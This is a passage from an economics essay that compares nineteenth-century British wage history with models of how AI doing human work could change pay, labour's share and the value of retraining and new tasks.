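That is small compared with the total rise in wages, which was about 89 per cent between 1860 and 1900 at the growth rate Allen gives. It matters more in explaining why wages grew faster than output per worker. Wages gained about 26 per cent on output per worker over those forty years, and cheap grain could explain between an eighth and a quarter of that gain. This part came from better terms of trade with foreign farmers, not from employers or landlords paying workers a larger share of what they produced. Before 1840, the terms of trade had moved against workers.

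Some British workers lost their jobs to the same imports. Heblich and colleagues compared more than 10,000 parishes according to how well their soil and climate suited wheat. Before 1850, parishes suited to wheat had grown at about the same rate as the others. By 1901 their population was 18 per cent lower than if they had kept pace, and property values were 24 per cent lower. Most of the extra migrants moved from the countryside to towns, where there was work.

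Millions of people also moved from Britain to North America and Australasia, which reduced the supply of labour at home. If emigration had made the workforce a tenth smaller, wages would have been about 8 per cent higher using the elasticity of −0.7, and about 5 per cent higher using the weights that Bouscasse and colleagues estimate for 1860. The evidence from Prussia is clearer. Bräuer and Kersting's *Trade shocks, labour markets and migration in the First Globalisation* finds that cheap American grain reduced employment and total income there. Income per head did not fall, which they attribute to the number of people who left.

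Allen regards food prices and emigration as secondary because his model leaves them out and still reproduces the later rise in wages. That inference is weaker for the years after 1860, when the model fits less well. He is probably right about the repeal of the Corn Laws, but cheap grain and emigration together could have added as much as a tenth to real wages in the last third of the century, which is too much to call incidental.

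### AI as a sudden growth in the workforce

In Allen's model, better techniques act like extra workers. AI systems that can do people's jobs resemble extra workers even more closely. Suppose that they double the effective workforce, so that AI does as much work as people do. With an elasticity of −0.7, pay would be multiplied by

$$2^{-0.7} \approx 0.62,$$

a fall of 38 per cent.

This number describes a farming society in which land was the most important input, nobody could make much more of it, and capital played a small part, so it does not apply to a modern economy. The table repeats the calculation using the fuller model of Bouscasse and colleagues, where the weight of an input is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1 per cent. The last row uses assumed weights for a modern economy.

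| | Weight of land | Weight of capital | Fall in pay if capital catches up | Fall in pay if capital stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England before 1760 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 38% | 41% |
| England in 1860 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 27% | 36% |
| Modern economy (assumed) | 0.05 | 0.35 | 5% | 24% |

In the pre-industrial economy it hardly mattered whether investment kept up, because land was the bottleneck. In a modern one it matters a great deal. Pay falls by about a quarter if twice as much labour has to share the same buildings and equipment, and by only a twentieth once investors have expanded them enough to bring the return on capital back to its old level. (None of these figures allows for AI raising productivity in other ways, for instance through research.)

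Income from AI labour goes to the AI's owners, whereas extra people would keep their own wages. In the last row, if capital catches up, output rises by about 90 per cent. Human and AI labour together still earn 60 per cent of income, but half of that now comes from AI, so workers' share drops from 60 to 30 per cent. Growth would bypass workers almost completely, even though their pay would barely fall.

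The calculation also assumes that AI increases the supply of every kind of work by the same proportion. If it mostly increases the supply of office work, office workers would lose more than the table shows, and many people in other jobs would gain, as handloom weavers did from cheap yarn.

### What would play the part of land?

Land-like scarcity can hold down pay only if AI and people need the same input and its supply is hard to increase. The main candidates for such an input are sites, energy and materials. Data centres need electricity and a place to connect to the grid. Robots would need metals, and robot factories would need space. Ricardo described this kind of competition for an input in his example of a farmer who feeds horses with the food that had supported fifty men.

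Some of these inputs are likely to stay scarcer than others. People can build more power stations, so over a decade or two electricity behaves more like capital than like land. Coal is an encouraging precedent because it freed Britain from a centuries-old limit on energy. New mines take longer to open than power stations take to build. Well-placed sites are the closest equivalent to farmland, partly because planning rules limit their use. If demand from AI outgrew supply, the owners of such inputs would gain, much as British landlords gained from the Corn Laws.

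Scarcity of this kind would also affect what pay can buy. AI should make software, design, advice and other mainly mental work cheaper. It would do less to lower the price of housing, heating or food, and could raise it by competing for land and power. Suppose a family spends 30 per cent of its budget on things whose price AI cuts in half, and 40 per cent on housing, energy and food. If housing, energy and food rise in price by 20 per cent and nothing else changes, the same purchases cost 7 per cent less than before. If they rise by 50 per cent, the total is 5 per cent higher. Poorer families usually spend a larger share of their budgets on necessities, so they would do worse than this family. British workers before 1840 similarly faced cheap cloth and expensive food.

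### Why births and emigration could not slow it

Human labour supply grows slowly. A child takes many years to become a worker, and Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that even a doubling of incomes raised English population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade. Rising productivity could therefore raise wages before population caught up. By contrast, a company with enough computing power can run another copy of an AI system as soon as it has a use for one, and high pay in an occupation gives it a reason to do so.

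Having fewer children would do little to offset this. If AI already did half of all work, shrinking the human workforce by a tenth would reduce the total supply of labour by only a twentieth, and the owners of AI could use more of it to make up the difference. Emigration helped workers in the nineteenth century because land was plentiful and labour scarce in America and Australia. An office worker displaced by AI would have trouble finding a similar destination, because companies in almost any country can use the same AI over the internet.

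The growth of this labour supply would slow when running another AI system no longer brought in enough money to cover its chips and electricity. In Malthus's theory, population stops growing when wages fall to what a family needs to live on, so workers' needs set a floor under pay. For AI, the floor is its running cost, which in some jobs could be less than a person can live on. Restrepo argues that total wages cannot fall even under AGI, but pay in particular jobs could still collapse. Expensive electricity would raise the floor and protect some wages, but it would also raise household bills.

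## Schooling, skills and new kinds of work

Extra workers, or AI systems that act like them, do less harm to people who can do something the newcomers can't. British workers could learn skills that machines made more valuable, such as maintaining a steam engine. They could also benefit from new tasks, such as driving a locomotive, a job that didn't exist before railways. New tasks usually require new skills, but the two raise pay under different conditions. Learning a skill raises pay if employers' need for it keeps up with the number of people who have it, while a new task does so if people can do it better or more cheaply than machines.

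### Little schooling and a flat skill premium

The skill premium, or how much more skilled workers earn than unskilled ones, hardly changed during the Industrial Revolution. Industry's need for skill may still have grown, because the premium can stay the same if schools train skilled workers as fast as demand for them rises. Suppose unskilled workers earn 20 shillings a week and skilled workers earn 30, a premium of 50 per cent. If a fifth of the workforce is skilled, average pay is 22 shillings. If demand and schooling then grow together until half the workforce is skilled, the premium is still 50 per cent, but average pay rises by 14 per cent to 25 shillings.

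A flat premium therefore suggests growing demand for skill if the number of skilled workers is growing, and little change in demand if it isn't. Before about 1850 there was little sign that the number was growing, at least judging by schooling. *Human Capital Formation During the First Industrial Revolution* (de Pleijt, Nuvolari and Weisdorf) reviews studies which found that male literacy stagnated, years of secondary schooling fell and the share of unskilled workers rose.

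Few jobs required reading. *Das Human-Kapital* (Galor and Moav, 2006) cites an estimate that in 1841 only 4.9 per cent of male workers and 2.2 per cent of female workers had occupations that strictly required literacy. One exception was the engineer Alexander Galloway, who said in 1824 that he turned away anyone who could not read and write, because he ran his works from drawings and written descriptions.

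### Did steam engines raise or lower skill?

De Pleijt, Nuvolari and Weisdorf also tested whether the new technology changed what workers needed to know. They counted the steam engines installed in each English county by 1800, 2,207 in all. They sorted 2.6 million men into four skill levels, using the occupations listed in baptism registers from 1813 to 1820. Counties with more engines per head had fewer unskilled men and more engineers, wrights and machine makers.

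The study used geology to rule out the possibility that counties that already had skilled workers simply bought more engines. Engines burned coal, which lies near Carboniferous rock, so counties with more of that rock installed more engines. The rock was unrelated to how developed or educated a county was before industry arrived. By this method, going from no engines to the number in the West Riding of Yorkshire (0.44 per 1,000 people) lowered the share of unskilled men by 13 percentage points, compared with an average share of 42 per cent.

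That works out to 295 fewer unskilled workers per engine, or about 650,000 for all the engines in England. Steam alone can't have caused a drop that large, because it was adding almost nothing to national productivity. De Pleijt and colleagues use engines as an indicator of new technology in general, and the estimate is more plausible if it reflects everything that came with coal and factories.

The same increase in engines, however, cut the number of primary schools per head by 64 per cent and widened the gap between men's and women's literacy by 11 percentage points. It had no clear effect on men's literacy. Most likely, early industry did need skills, but people learned them at work. De Pleijt and colleagues think the main change was farm labourers moving into factory jobs that required somewhat more skill, rather than factories replacing skilled artisans. They also note that in nineteenth-century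 France, by contrast, places with more steam engines had higher literacy and more schools.

### Why industrialists came to want schools

Later in the century, British industrialists began to ask for public education. Galor and Moav argue that they did so to protect their profits. As industrialists accumulated machinery, its productivity depended more on skilled workers, so a shortage of skill reduced the return on capital. Working families could not fund enough schooling themselves because nobody would lend to them against a child's future earnings.

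Individual employers had little reason to pay for schools, since the people they trained could leave for a competitor. James Kitson, a Leeds ironmaster, told a parliamentary committee in 1867–68 that manufacturers who founded schools would do so "that others may reap the benefit". That left the state to pay. Industrialists also had a reason to want schooling for everyone instead of a select few. Each extra year of schooling adds less to a person's skills than the one before, so a given amount of teaching produces more skill in total if many children share it.

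Foreign competition made the matter urgent. Britain had won most of the prizes at the Great Exhibition of 1851, but at the Paris Exhibition of 1867 it led in only 10 of 90 classes of manufactures. The Education Act of 1870 made the government responsible for ensuring elementary schooling for all, although schooling was not yet free or compulsory. The share of children aged 5 to 14 in public primary schools rose from 11 per cent in 1855 to 25 per cent in 1870 and 74 per cent in 1900. (Some of the later pupils might otherwise have gone to private schools, so these figures probably exaggerate the growth in education.)

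Galor and Moav tested this by looking at how members of Parliament voted on the Balfour Act of 1902, which created state secondary schools. Members from counties whose industries used more skilled labour were more likely to support it. This is decent evidence of what industrialists wanted in 1902, but weaker evidence of what they wanted in 1870, when the main step towards mass schooling took place. A rival explanation is that workers got schools by getting the vote.

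### Schooling came too late to start the rise in wages

Mass schooling can't have started the rise in wages. Real consumption wages grew by 0.86 per cent a year between 1830 and 1860 on Allen's figures and by 1.01 per cent on Crafts's, but in 1855 only about one child in nine was in a public primary school. The 1870 Act took years to affect the workforce. Even in 1880, every worker over 20 had been at least ten when it passed.

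Schooling could have helped to sustain growth. Male literacy rose from about 65 per cent in the early Industrial Revolution to nearly 100 per cent by the end of the nineteenth century. Yet the skill premium stayed roughly flat, which Galor and Moav take to mean that demand for educated workers grew along with the supply.

It is harder to judge how much schooling contributed to the rise in pay. If the average worker in 1900 had three more years of schooling than in 1860, and each year raised pay by 5 per cent, schooling would have raised pay by 16 per cent. The total rise was about 89 per cent at Allen's growth rate. These assumptions are only illustrative, but schooling would need to have raised pay by much more than this to explain most of the increase.

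### How new tasks offset automation

New tasks can create work for people before a new generation of children grows up. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a list of tasks, some done by people and others by machines. Automation displaces people from existing tasks. New tasks bring people back into production, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call a reinstatement effect.

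In a simple version there are 100 tasks, and each always receives 1 per cent of all spending. If people do a fraction *h* of the tasks, labour's share of income is also *h*, and average pay is *h* times output per worker.

Suppose people do 60 of 100 tasks and machines then take over six of those. The fraction *h* drops from 0.60 to 0.54, so pay rises only if output per worker goes up by more than 11 per cent. In this model, machines that are only slightly cheaper than the people they replace reduce pay the most, because they raise output the least. If the economy has a fixed amount of capital and machines do the six tasks 30 per cent more cheaply than people, output rises by about 1.4 per cent and pay falls by 9 per cent. If they do them 90 per cent more cheaply, output rises by about 14 per cent and pay by 3 per cent.

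Now suppose six new tasks for people replace six old ones that machines used to do. Labour's share returns to 60 per cent, and pay rises by 11 per cent even if output stays the same. This happens only if people can do the new tasks more cheaply than machines. If machines do them from the start, output may grow but *h* stays at 0.54.

Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude from American industry data that displacement sped up and reinstatement weakened over the three decades before 2019. Because they infer the number of new tasks partly from changes in labour's share within industries, their figures are useful for describing what happened but are not an independent test of whether new tasks raise labour's share.

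### New occupations in Britain

Acemoglu and Johnson say that new tasks became central to British industry no earlier than the railway age of the 1830s, and became widespread only after about 1850. Railways needed drivers, signalmen and station clerks, whose work machines had not done before and would not soon take over. Pay started to grow faster after 1830, which fits the timing of these new tasks better than the timing of mass schooling.

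The match is loose, though. Wages were already growing between 1830 and 1850, when by this account new tasks were not yet widespread. Investment and steam power were also increasing over the same decades. If Crafts is right that labour's share held up after 1800, there was no lost share for new tasks to restore. They would only have needed to keep pace with automation, which affected a small part of the workforce.

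Social tables show another change, which began earlier. The lower middle class, which included shopkeepers and clerks, grew from 8.6 per cent of families in 1798 to 15.4 per cent in 1846. Most of these occupations were old, but their growth matters for the dispute about wages because Allen's constant mark-up for people outside manual work doesn't allow for it.

Suppose a lower-middle-class family earned twice as much as a working-class one. The move of nearly 7 per cent of families from the working class into the lower middle class would then have raised the average income of the two groups by about 6 per cent, even if neither group's income changed. The effect on pay was probably smaller, because part of a shopkeeper's income was a return on the shop and its stock, but Allen's series still somewhat understates the growth of average earnings.

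### How much American work is new?

The best measurements of new work come from the United States. When Americans write their job on a census form, Census Bureau staff look it up in an index of about 35,000 titles. Managers may add a title that keeps turning up but doesn't fit any entry. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared successive editions of this index and removed new titles that merely reworded old ones. They estimate that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had job titles added since 1940. The proportion was 74 per cent among professionals and 46 per cent in production jobs.

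The 60 per cent figure is approximate, because the Census Bureau doesn't count the people in each title. If a third of the titles in an occupation are new, Autor and colleagues assume that a third of its workers hold them. When they checked this against the full 1940 census, occupations with more new titles did have more people in those titles, but the increase was less than proportional, so the true share could well be lower. A new title also doesn't always mean a new activity. The index added "Technician, fingernail" in 2000, long after people started paying for manicures, because the job had become common enough to list.

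Autor and colleagues also examined which inventions lead to new work. Using software that measures how close two texts are in meaning, they compared US patents with descriptions of jobs. They classed a patent as augmenting an occupation if it resembled what the occupation produces, and as automating it if it resembled the tasks its workers perform. A patent for repairing fingernails augments beauticians, for example, and one for processing mail automatically replaces mail handlers. (A patent can count as both.)

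Occupations with more augmenting patents gained more new job titles and more employment, while those with more automating patents gained no extra titles and lost employment. The pattern held when the team looked only at patents that followed from breakthroughs twenty years earlier, which makes it less likely that growing occupations were simply attracting inventors.

Automation doesn't reliably create new work in the occupations it affects, and new jobs elsewhere may not suit the people who lose work. From 1940 to 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since 1980, it has mostly been in well-paid professions and, for people without a college education, in low-paid personal and health services. The job losses associated with patents for technologies that automate work also seem to have grown since 1980, while the job gains from patents for technologies that augment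 workers have not.

### Retraining against the speed of AI

A skill protects someone from AI only if AI makes it more valuable and does not master it while the person is still learning it. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models a case where both conditions hold. Some workers in the model, such as machine-learning engineers, are needed to build AI. AI replaces others, such as routine coders and translators. As AI improves, the builders' pay grows faster than GDP, while the pay of replaceable workers falls outright. Pay for everyone else, including nurses and managers, grows at the same rate as GDP.

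The reasoning is short. AI does the same work as replaceable workers, so while firms use both, its price must equal their wage. That price must also cover the cost of making AI, including the builders' pay. Combining the two gives

$$\frac{\text{builders' pay}}{\text{replaceable workers' pay}} = (\text{constant} \times \text{AI productivity})^{1/\alpha}$$

where α is the fraction of the cost of making AI that goes to builders. If α is one half, doubling AI's productivity makes the pay ratio four times as large. The number of people in each group does not appear in the formula. As long as the two kinds of work coexist, many people could retrain as builders without eroding the advantage.

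That would be a strong argument for retraining if, as Jackson and Kanik assume, AI could not replace the people who build it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested something close to this assumption. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent ran them. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of the 24 human experts on each task. The efficiency of the best models on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025. AI research also involves choosing which problems to work on, but people spend years acquiring the skill that *TasteVal* tested.

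AI has also improved quickly at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, when a student who had started a three-year course at the index's launch would have been about a third of the way through.

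British schooling took decades to change the workforce, which was soon enough because demand for literate workers lasted for generations. Retraining workers in response to AI would have to be much faster, or teach skills that AI will be slow to acquire. Physical trades are the obvious candidates for now. But if large numbers of office workers trained as electricians, electricians' pay would fall unless demand for electrical work grew as fast as the number of electricians.

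Galor and Moav argue that industrialists paid taxes for schools because they needed educated people to work with their machines. By that logic, if AI supplies the skill instead, owners of capital lose that reason to pay for other people's education. Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate that AI hardware and highly skilled workers are still complements, though only just, which suggests that the reason had not disappeared by 2024.

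### Would AI take the new tasks as well?

New tasks may no longer give people the head start over machines that they used to. A power loom could not drive a train, but a general AI system can attempt many new tasks as soon as someone describes them.

Suppose two new tasks appear each year in the economy of 100 tasks, each replacing the oldest one, and people do each new task for 30 years before machines take it over. People then do 2 × 30 = 60 of the tasks, and labour's share is 60 per cent. If AI shortened the 30 years to five, people would eventually do only ten tasks, and labour's share would fall to 10 per cent. New tasks would have to appear six times as fast to keep the share at 60 per cent. If they didn't appear any faster, pay would rise only if output per worker grew more than sixfold.

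New occupations also take time to grow. In the 1910 census the Wright brothers gave their occupation as "Inventor, aeroplane", but "Airplane designer" entered the census index only in 1950. "Artificial intelligence specialist" entered it in 2000. If AI learns new kinds of work within a few years of their appearance, those occupations may never employ many people.

*TasteVal* is evidence for this worry, since designing an experiment nobody has run before is about as new as a task gets. Evidence from the same autumn points the other way. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI graded six recent models by hand on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent of the available marks and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. On research tasks, the models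 reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

The results are compatible. *TasteVal* measures how efficiently a model uses experiments, and the model can learn from each result. Epoch's tasks required something closer to editorial judgement, and the models had no score to improve along the way. The tasks also came from a single organisation, which judged the models by its own standard.

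If AI lacks judgement, directing and checking it could become a large new occupation. People have an advantage in checking because the models in Epoch's tests rated their own output above better human work. A benchmark from Anthropic gives a rough idea of the gap in judgement between people and models. It measures how often a model agrees with experienced researchers about which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Anthropic estimates that other researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77 per cent of the time. Fable 5, an earlier model, reached 60 per cent at its best, and guessing would give 50.

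That lead is modest, and AI companies are trying to teach their models the same skill. Human review of AI's work also has to be worth the delay. If AI finishes in an hour what takes a person a day to review, customers may accept more mistakes in return for speed, except where mistakes are expensive.

### Work that buyers want a person to do

Some work could stay with people however good AI becomes, because customers care who does it. Live performance, competitive sport and some kinds of care and therapy are plausible examples. People still buy concert tickets even though they have long been able to listen to recordings instead.

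Customers' preference for human work doesn't protect every craft. Most buyers of cotton cloth did not care whether a person or a machine had woven it. In other cases customers want a person only because they don't yet trust the machine, and that preference will fade as the machine improves.

If machines did everything else, labour's share of national income would equal the share of national spending that went on human work. Suppose the owners of AI received most of the national income and invested half of all national income in more machines. If the other half went on consumption, and 40 per cent of that was spent on human work, labour's share would be 20 per cent. If output per worker had also risen tenfold, average pay would still be more than three times its level when workers received 60 per cent of the old output. Workers could buy far more goods, but their pay would depend heavily on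 what the owners of AI chose to buy.

The American record shows that demand of this kind can create occupations. The census index added "Hypnotherapist" in 1980, "Sommelier" in 2010 and "Drama therapist" in 2018. Autor and colleagues find that changes in the population's age structure altered what people wanted to buy, and that this also led to new job titles, notably in personal services that technology had barely touched. Those services have mostly paid badly. Many are easy to enter, as handloom weaving was, so people displaced from other jobs could crowd into them. If the number of carers doubled while spending on care stayed the same, each carer would earn half as much.

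## Wages when AI can do all work

Machines have never been able to do every kind of work, so history can't show what would happen to pay if they could. Ricardo thought in 1821 that employers would then have no use for labour. But in Restrepo's model of AGI, people would on average earn at least as much as without AI, although labour's share of income would tend to zero.

As in most models of this kind, output is a single good, so the real product wage equals the real consumption wage. The model therefore leaves out the possibility that AI makes software cheap while housing and energy become expensive.

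### What people would earn

Restrepo starts from two premises. The first is that AGI exists. The second is that compute is limited at any moment but grows without bound. (For physical work, "compute" stands for a bundle of computing power and energy that controls machines.)

He then divides work into two kinds. Work is a bottleneck if output can grow indefinitely only if the amount of that work or its price does too. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and doing science. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within limits. He suggests that arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics might qualify.

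To see how the results follow, suppose each unit of output takes one unit of planning and one of building. There are 100 workers, and each can do one unit of either in a year. Without AI, 50 workers plan and 50 build, so output is 50 units and each worker earns half a unit of output. Now suppose AGI can do a unit of planning with 1 unit of compute and a unit of building with 4.

As compute grows, machines take over the planning first. But 100 people can build only 100 units a year, so output can't exceed that until machines build too. Restrepo proves more generally that machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while some supplementary work may stay entirely with people.

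Once machines do both jobs, a unit of output costs 5 units of compute. Someone who builds saves 4 units of compute and someone who plans saves only 1, so all the workers build, and together they are worth 400 units of compute. With *Q* units of actual compute, output is

$$\frac{Q + 400}{5} = 0.2\,Q + 80.$$

Total output is now the sum of what compute and labour each produce. An extra worker adds 0.8 units of output however much compute there is, so competing employers pay 0.8. In general, people with a given skill earn the value of the compute needed to replace them in whichever of their tasks is hardest for machines. People who do supplementary work that has not been automated earn less than the cost of the compute that could replace them, because otherwise firms would automate the work.

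| | Compute | Output | Pay per worker | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| AI can plan but not build | 1,000 | 100 | 1.0 | 100% |
| AGI | 1,000 | 280 | 0.8 | 29% |
| AGI with more compute | 10,000 | 2,080 | 0.8 | 4% |

With AGI, workers earn 60 per cent more than they would without any AI. But further growth comes from compute and goes to the owners of that compute, so labour's share of income tends to zero.

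Pay can still rise if AI also does research, as it does in an extension of the model, because the resulting technology makes both compute and people more productive. Suppose compute grows by 30 per cent a year and ideas get harder to find at a rate that lets technology grow a third as fast as compute. The model then implies that output grows by about 40 per cent a year and production workers' pay by about 10 per cent. Labour's share of income still tends to zero, but these workers' living standards double roughly every seven years.

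### Why comparative advantage does not protect labour's share

Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage is a common reason for optimism about AI. Two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. By the same reasoning, people will always have something worth doing, however capable machines become.

The example confirms this, since everyone has a job in building. But comparative advantage doesn't determine how well the job pays. If AI left all the building to people, it would soon produce far more plans than 100 workers could carry out, so it has to build as well. Once it does, nobody will pay a builder more than the cost of the compute needed to do the same work.

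Restrepo points out that in Ricardo's two-country example, only one country has to specialise completely. If one country is much larger, as AI would be in this analogy, it makes both goods and its costs set their relative price.

### Could workers do better without AI?

Restrepo uses a thought experiment to argue that total wages can't fall below their level without AI. Suppose a small but representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way. In the example, ten of them would together make 5 units there, but they earn 8 in the AI economy, so they are better off staying. If they earned less than 5 in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output, which is impossible because a competitive economy already maximizes output.

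This argument holds only if labour and compute are the only scarce inputs. Suppose the ten workers also had to rent land, and demand from AI companies had pushed the rent up to 3 units. They would keep only 2 of the 5 units they made, so being able to leave would guarantee them much less.

Restrepo acknowledges this but thinks the danger is limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that the combined income from wages and such inputs would still rise, and that people own those inputs just as they own their labour. But this combined rise might not help someone who rents a home and owns no land.

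### Gradual and sudden paths

Wages depend on the route to AGI as well as the end point. On one path, compute is the constraint. AI could do the work early on, but firms automate each task only when they have compute to spare. Restrepo finds that total wages then rise continuously, though people with a particular skill can still lose for a while. As machines take over one of their tasks, their pay gradually falls with the price of compute until they have all moved to the tasks that remain.

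On the other path, compute is plentiful and algorithms are the constraint, so firms automate each task as soon as AI can do it. The second row of the table shows an economy in which AI can plan but not build. Workers earn 1.0, twice as much as without AI, because only building limits output. Handloom weavers were in the same position when yarn became cheap. Once AI can also build, workers' pay immediately drops to 0.8, while output nearly triples.

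Total wages fall by a fifth here. This doesn't contradict the argument about the zone without AI, because that argument compares AGI with an economy that has no compute at all. In *Discussion*, their published comments on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that workers today start from partial automation, and that it is unclear whether they would gain from full automation. They are right, and this considerably weakens Restrepo's most reassuring result. Workers whose skills are scarce because AI can't yet replace them have the most to lose.

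Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture of the two paths, with some tasks waiting for cheaper compute and others for better algorithms.

### How much compute would it take?

In the model, labour's share can't exceed human computing power as a fraction of all computing power. If *H* is the compute needed to replace everyone, then

$$\text{labour's share} \le \frac{H}{Q + H}.$$

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹. If each of 8 billion people performs 10¹⁶, their combined total, *H*, is 8 × 10²⁵. The ceiling on labour's share is therefore above 99.99 per cent today, too high to have any effect. It would fall to half once compute equalled *H*, at 80,000 times today's amount.

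In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, the estimate is that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it tripled every year, an 80,000-fold increase would take

$$\frac{\ln 80{,}000}{\ln 3} \approx 10 \text{ years.}$$

The ceiling would then fall quickly, to 25 per cent a year later and 10 per cent the year after that.

Better software would bring this forward, because AI would need less compute to replace each person. Thompson and colleagues report that algorithms for language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2014 and 2023, roughly tripling in efficiency each year. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* gives an annual improvement of 2.5 to 3.5 times on general tests and more than ten times on maths and coding. The table shows how long the ceiling would take to reach half under different assumptions.

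| Operations a second to replace one person | Growth in compute needed | Compute doubles every two years | Compute triples every year | Compute and software efficiency both triple every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 8,000-fold | 26 years | 8 years | 4 years |
| 10¹⁶ | 80,000-fold | 33 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| 10¹⁷ | 800,000-fold | 39 years | 12 years | 6 years |
| 10¹⁸ | 8,000,000-fold | 46 years | 14 years | 7 years |

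Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of a thousand, but while compute is tripling every year, that changes the wait by only about six years. The growth rate matters more. If compute grew only at the pace of Moore's law, doubling about every two years, the wait would be three times as long.

The starting figures probably make the wait look too long. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counts AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they already provide about 15 times the 10²¹ operations a second in the example, which shortens the ten-year wait by two and a half years. Fewer than half of the world's people have jobs, and those jobs take up less than a quarter of the hours in a year, while chips can run all the time. Counting only the hours people work would shorten the wait by about another two years.

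However, most of the growth in compute would have to come from better chips and software, because companies can't keep tripling it just by buying more chips. The chips in that count would draw over 10 gigawatts. Reaching 8 × 10²⁵ operations a second would take more than 5,000 times as many, and powering them would take over ten times as much electricity as the world now generates.

Thompson and colleagues criticise Restrepo for taking the growth of compute for granted. They note that the quality-adjusted price of microprocessors fell by 48 per cent a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8 per cent a year between 2008 and 2013. Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate that the price of AI hardware fell by 97 per cent between 2013 and 2024, or about 27 per cent a year. Even at that rate, falling prices alone would take decades to produce a 5,000-fold improvement.

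These figures are based on the assumptions that AGI already exists, that it needs about as many operations as a brain, and that there are enough robots for physical work, so none of them is a forecast of when labour's share will fall to half. Thompson and colleagues warn that some abilities might need enormous amounts of compute, which could delay AGI. Labour's share could also fall long before the ceiling forces it to.

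### How pay could rise and then collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model how wages change as the economy moves toward full automation. They divide work into very small tasks, rank the tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines steadily become able to do tasks higher in the ranking.

New occupations don't add to this list. Writing prompts for AI is a new job, but Korinek and Suh argue that it combines old tasks such as deciding what you want, reading a result and judging whether it is good enough. If they are right, new jobs can't restore labour's share of income once AI can do all the small tasks.

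The tasks are complements, so output depends on having enough of each. Automation at first raises pay, because capital is plentiful and can do more of the work, while people concentrate on what is left. As it continues, capital has to cover more and more tasks while people crowd into fewer. Labour loses its scarcity once each remaining human task has as much labour as each automated task has capital, which happens when the automated fraction reaches

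$$\frac{K}{K + L}$$

where *K* is capital and *L* is labour. With ten units of capital per worker, that is 10/11, or 91 per cent of tasks. In one illustration with an elasticity of 0.2 between tasks, pay rises until machines do about 83 per cent of tasks and then falls by about 85 per cent before they reach 91. A worker who judged the future by past experience would have no warning.

After wages fall, people earn exactly what they would have earned without automation. Korinek and Suh therefore agree with Restrepo about the floor under wages, and they also show how far above it wages may be before they fall. With the values used in their main simulations, the floor is 64 per cent below the starting wage.

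Investment can hold off the collapse in pay, because more capital makes labour relatively scarcer. If some tasks always remain for people, capital can grow by 18 per cent a year in the long run with the same values. Pay then keeps rising as long as the fraction of tasks reserved for people shrinks by less than 18 per cent a year, and collapses if the fraction shrinks faster. Faster automation raises pay growth until that fraction is shrinking by 9 per cent a year, and lowers it beyond that point.

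Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, never all | Rises by about 2 per cent a year, roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | Every task after 20 years | Rises slightly, then collapses before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task after 5 years | Collapses after about 3 years |
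| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but never all | Collapses, then starts to recover around year 9 |

In the bout of automation, as in Allen's account of Britain, investment eventually lets pay grow again. This happens only because people still have tasks that machines can't do. In the two AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year, but no amount of saving restores wages.

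Some of the extensions are more hopeful. If AI also speeds up research, better technology raises pay along with everything else. Wages could keep growing under AGI if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests. Deliberately slowing automation would help workers too, but society would give up a growing part of output. Adding a fixed input such as minerals, however, hurts workers. If it receives 10 per cent of income, pay peaks after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario.

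### When better machines must raise average pay

Collapsing wages seem to contradict Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, who argue that new technology should normally raise the average wage. Their reasoning is easiest to follow in an economy with one good and one kind of worker. Competition and constant returns mean that workers receive whatever is left of output after capital has earned its return:

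$$wL = Y - (r + d)K$$

where *w* is the real wage, *r* is the interest rate and *d* is the fraction of capital that wears out each year.

Suppose output is 100, capital is 250, and *r* and *d* add up to 16 per cent. Capital then gets 40 and workers get the remaining 60. If a new technique raises output to 120 with the same capital and the interest rate doesn't change, capital still gets 40, so workers get 80. Firms may then add more capital, but it earns only what it adds to output, so it doesn't reduce what workers get.

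For an economy with many goods and many kinds of worker, Caselli and Manning prove that the average real wage rises if investment goods, such as machines, don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. They also prove that at least one kind of worker gains whatever happens to those prices, and that everyone gains if people can move between occupations so freely that relative pay stays fixed. The price condition has generally held, because machines have been getting cheaper relative to consumer goods. Moving that freely between occupations is much less realistic for people in mid-career, as the handloom weavers found.

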